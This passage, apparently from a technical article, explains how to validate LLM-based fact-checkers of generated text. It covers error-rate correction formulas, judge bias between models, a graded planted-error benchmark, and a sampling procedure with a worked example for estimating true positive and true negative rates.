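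| Texts | No correction | Formula | Cutoff that matches the human error rate | Cutoff with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimate worse on three of the four sets. Its error was largest, averaging 65.6 points, when the rates came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's news summaries. Less than 1 percent of the claims in those summaries were unsupported, too few to estimate t.

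Setting the cutoff to match the human error rate worked best, but it does not make single verdicts more reliable. False alarms and missed errors cancel out at that cutoff, but they may not for a system with a very different error rate. The cutoff with the best balanced accuracy did worse than no correction on every set, so a developer has to decide first whether to use the checker to estimate error rates or to screen single claims.

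In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can strengthen a wrong conclusion. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the formula with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with s + t − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

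A method called PPI++ did better, putting Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap. It starts from the average human label for each system and adjusts it by the difference between the verifier's scores on all the texts and its scores on the labeled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the verifier is weaker. PPI++ needs labels for every system, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labeled texts contain a different share of errors from the rest.

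### A test with graded errors

Most benchmarks test only whether a checker can tell consistent texts from inconsistent ones. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall steadily as a text gets worse. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and made five versions of each answer:

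1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is level 0.
2. A program finds phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities, and leaves out any that share words with the question.
3. The model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program divides the top ones into four groups that each mix more and less important facts.
4. The model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong details. Each version keeps the earlier errors, so level 4 has the most.

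Two evaluators checked the altered answers to 20 of the questions by comparing them with a human expert's versions, without knowing which was which. On levels 1 to 4, 82.5 percent of the 80 comparisons ended in a tie. Agreement between the evaluators was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.113, partly because they so often saw no difference. The comparison suggests that the model follows the instructions about as well as a person, but it does not show that readers would rank the five levels in the intended order.

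The next table shows how closely scores followed the levels. A perfect metric would have a Kendall's tau of −1.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade from 1 to 5 | Six open models | −0.70 to −0.86 | −0.62 to −0.74 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claims split by a language model, judged by an entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
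| The same | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |

The methods that split answers into claims were best at ranking severity. Llama 3.3 was used both ways and did better when it split answers into claims (−0.94) than when it gave an overall grade (−0.86), so the advantage is not just due to using a better model.

However, the test favors claim-splitting methods. It defines severity as the number of altered details, which those methods also count, and a five-point scale leaves little room for small differences. In an example about whom the United States won independence from, level 1 changes a date, but "British rule" becomes "Spanish rule" only at level 4. A judge that scored mainly the answer to the question could reasonably give levels 1 to 3 the same score.

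All the methods compared each answer with the correct one, so the test does not show how well reference-free checkers rank errors by severity. The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, and all the models are now old.

### Planted and natural errors

Testers who plant errors already know where those errors are, and they can make rare but serious ones as common as the test requires. Planted errors also expose crude failures in metrics. Gharsallah and colleagues cite GO FIGURE, a 2021 study in which ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more inserted errors.

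But planted errors can differ from the ones models make on their own. People wrote every error in BUMP, a set of 889 summary pairs that differ by one error, because model-written errors were systematically different. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that true details missing from the source were much easier to catch once annotators had replaced them with false ones, which suggests that the difference can be large. An instruction to make a text incorrect produces false details, so a test built that way will probably overstate how many natural errors a checker finds.

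Natural errors are therefore better for estimating error rates, while planted errors are useful for testing whether a checker can detect a particular kind of error at all. A planted-error test should also include harmless edits, as Ramprasad and Wallace's did, because otherwise a checker that lowers its score after any change would look sensitive to facts. Gharsallah and colleagues did not include this control.

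### Validating a checker in a new domain

The procedure below combines these findings. The sample sizes are calculated for illustration and should change with the error rate and the precision needed.

1. Write the labeling rules first. They should settle the unit (claim, sentence or whole text) and common disputes, such as added first names, rounded numbers and obvious inferences.
2. Collect texts from every system to be compared, using the same prompts and real documents from the domain. About 2,000 claims per system, from at least 200 documents, is a reasonable start. Keep a separate set for choosing the prompt and cutoff. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* tests checkers without adjusting the cutoff for each dataset, but its maintainers recommend exploring this in practice.
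3. Run the checker, then draw random samples from both the claims it flagged and the claims it accepted. Labeling only flagged claims would leave the missed errors uncounted.
4. Have two people label each sampled claim without seeing the verdict. Let them discuss disagreements, and record the cases that remain debatable separately.
5. Scale the results up to the full set and calculate the rates.

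Suppose the checker flags 300 of a system's 2,000 claims as unsupported. Annotators label 150 of these and find 60 unsupported, which implies 120 among all 300. They also label 250 of the 1,700 accepted claims and find 5 unsupported, which implies 34 missed errors. In total, about 154 of the system's claims are unsupported and 92 percent are supported. The checker catches 120 of the 154 unsupported claims, for a true negative rate of 78 percent, and accepts 1,666 of the 1,846 supported claims, for a true positive rate of 90 percent.

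The true negative rate is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on the five missed errors. Chance variation in that number alone means the rate could be from 61 to 89 percent. If the share of errors stayed the same, labeling 600 accepted claims instead of 250 would narrow the range to between 67 and 86 percent. Most of the labeling effort should therefore go to accepted claims when errors are rare.

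A validation report should include:

- the true positive and true negative rates for each system, with confidence intervals and the number of labeled claims behind them
- the share of flags that are correct, since this determines how much time reviewers will waste
- the estimated and human error rates for each system, for single claims and for whole texts
- separate results for heavily copied claims, heavy paraphrases and claims that combine distant parts of a document
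- the agreement between annotators and the share of debatable cases

Fiedler also recommends reporting s + t − 1 for each system and the difference between systems, both with confidence intervals. If the difference is clearly not zero, the systems need separate labels and their uncorrected scores are not comparable. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the rates are equal, especially with a small sample. In Fiedler's test on math questions, the intervals included zero, but the formula with shared rates gave a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

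The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents instead of single claims. The rates apply only to the checker, prompt, cutoff and systems tested, so changing any of them requires a new sample of labels.
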